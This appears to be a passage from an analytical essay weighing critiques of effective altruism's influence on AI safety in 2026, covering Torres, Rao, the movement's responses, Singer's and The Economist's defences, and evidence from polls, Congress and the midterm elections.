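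The claim about distraction is harder to support. Americans gave plenty of attention to present harms in 2026, including chatbots that hurt children and data centres that raise electricity bills. Kremer's group campaigns about children and asks for checks on the most powerful models at the same time. But the claim may still hold for research money, because donors who spend $10 million on preventing extinction can't also spend it on protecting data workers. Gebru and Torres would have a better case if they showed that those donors would otherwise have funded such work.

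Torres (2026) also worries about money in a more recent essay, *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. The essay calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicts that its sale of shares to the public will bring the movement billions of dollars. Whether it does depends on what Anthropic's employees and early investors do with their gains. Torres also discusses Bankman-Fried's fraud and the manor near Oxford that one of the movement's organisations bought. Both raise fair questions about the judgement of the movement's leaders, but neither is much evidence about AI.

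The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* similarly argues that the movement gives very rich people a moral excuse for getting richer, though it acknowledges that some effective altruists fund worthwhile projects. This is a useful warning about Anthropic, whose founders need a great deal of money to carry out their plan and have a strong incentive to believe it is good for the world.

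### Rao on institutional power

Venkatesh Rao, a blogger who has known many rationalists for nearly 20 years, tries to avoid the usual argument about who is an effective altruist. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) writes about an "EA formation" that extends through philanthropy, rationalism, AI safety research, AI policy and parts of the AI industry. He counts a person as part of it if its ideas have shaped how they think and act. By that definition, Amodei could truthfully deny being an effective altruist and still be part of the formation.

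Rao objects to effective altruism's combination of abstract moral reasoning with an unusually strong urge to act on the conclusions, though he doesn't think its aims are bad. He thinks its members are good at expressing uncertainty within a model but bad at doubting the model itself. For example, two people might argue over whether the chance of a catastrophe is 60% or 80% and never ask whether such a number means anything. They might also assume that all moral concerns should be measured on one scale, and that they are the right people to measure them.

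This applies quite well to Carlsmith's six premises, which give a precise answer to a question that may not have one. It applies less well to the movement as a whole, whose members disagree about longtermism. Rao's definition is so broad that almost anyone who works on AI safety could fit it, which makes it hard to say how much power the formation has or whether its members use that power together.

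His worry about power doesn't depend on any of this. A few donors and companies do have a lot of influence over AI safety, and voters didn't choose them. Shyam Sankar of the defence contractor Palantir made the point more harshly, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. He compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism because in both, he said, a small enlightened group restricts everyone else for their own good. But the same complaint applies to the executives who want to build AI quickly, including those who sell it to armies. If Congress made the rules, the public wouldn't have to trust either group as much.

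### How the movement replied

Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, treated the attacks as an opportunity. He told AFP in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand, and that the movement could explain them better. He also said that effective altruism and AI safety are not the same thing, since global health has received much more of the money for years.

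That is a good answer to people who think the movement cares only about AI, but it doesn't answer those who object to the movement's work on AI. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no leader, even though "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

Peter Singer, whose ideas inspired the movement's founders, at first took the Defense Department's slogan for satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he writes that GiveWell's donors have given over $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends, which GiveWell estimates will save more than 340,000 lives. That is about $7,600 a life. The estimate is GiveWell's own, but even a much lower one would be a reason to reject the memo's picture of effective altruists as indifferent to the living. Singer also points out that Alan Turing was warning about intelligent machines in the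 1950s, decades before effective altruism existed.

The Economist offered a more independent but qualified defence. Its editorial, which the Hindustan Times ran in India as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, praises the movement's charitable work and its record of predicting AI progress. It says that dismissing effective altruists as a cult of fanatics is too crude, and notes that several recent accidents resemble scenarios they wrote about years ago. But it describes some of their moral conclusions as odd and dangerous, and argues that the movement probably sped up AI by creating more competing laboratories.

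### How much influence?

Sacks, Torres, Rao and The Economist disagree about nearly everything else, but they all treat the movement as very influential. Some of its supporters do too. Hoeijmakers told AFP that it is now "really influencing the world", and a geneticist at one of its conferences thought nobody would take AI risk very seriously without its pioneers.

People involved in particular decisions often claim less influence. Tallinn thinks Anthropic would have raised about as much money without him, and Christiano thinks others would soon have developed RLHF. Both could be right even if the movement as a whole mattered a great deal, because each is describing a single investment or invention. But everyone involved has some reason to prefer their own account. Sacks benefits from having a powerful enemy, a movement that seems powerful attracts donors, and people accused of speeding up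 a dangerous technology would like to think it would have been developed anyway.

The evidence on policy suggests that the movement's power in Washington is modest. By mid-November its allies had won hearings and attention, but Congress hadn't passed the AI safety legislation they wanted, and Trump had preferred a voluntary accord. The movement has had more success in putting AI safety on the agenda, though the Hugging Face attack would probably have led to bills and hearings without help from campaigners.

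Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. She notes that opposition to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its attacks. The attacks may have backfired by publicising the argument, but they came so soon after the break-in and Coxon's post that nobody can tell which of these changed people's minds.

Candidates who favoured AI regulation did well in November's midterm elections. Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* reports that Tomorrow Together, a political committee that supports such candidates, saw its choices win all six races it spent money on. This is less impressive if it backed favourites, since six candidates with an 85% chance each would all win about 38% of the time. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their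 vote for Congress, but more named the cost of living, corruption, immigration enforcement and the war with Iran.

Voters were much clearer about data centres. In 44 of the 45 local and state votes with complete counts, they backed new restrictions or rejected new projects. Campaigners had mostly talked about noise, pollution and electricity bills, so these results are poor evidence that effective altruists persuaded the public to fear extinction from AI. The Center for AI Safety, which shares that fear, expects the restrictions to do little to reduce the risk, because companies can build in other states or countries and can improve their models without new data centres.
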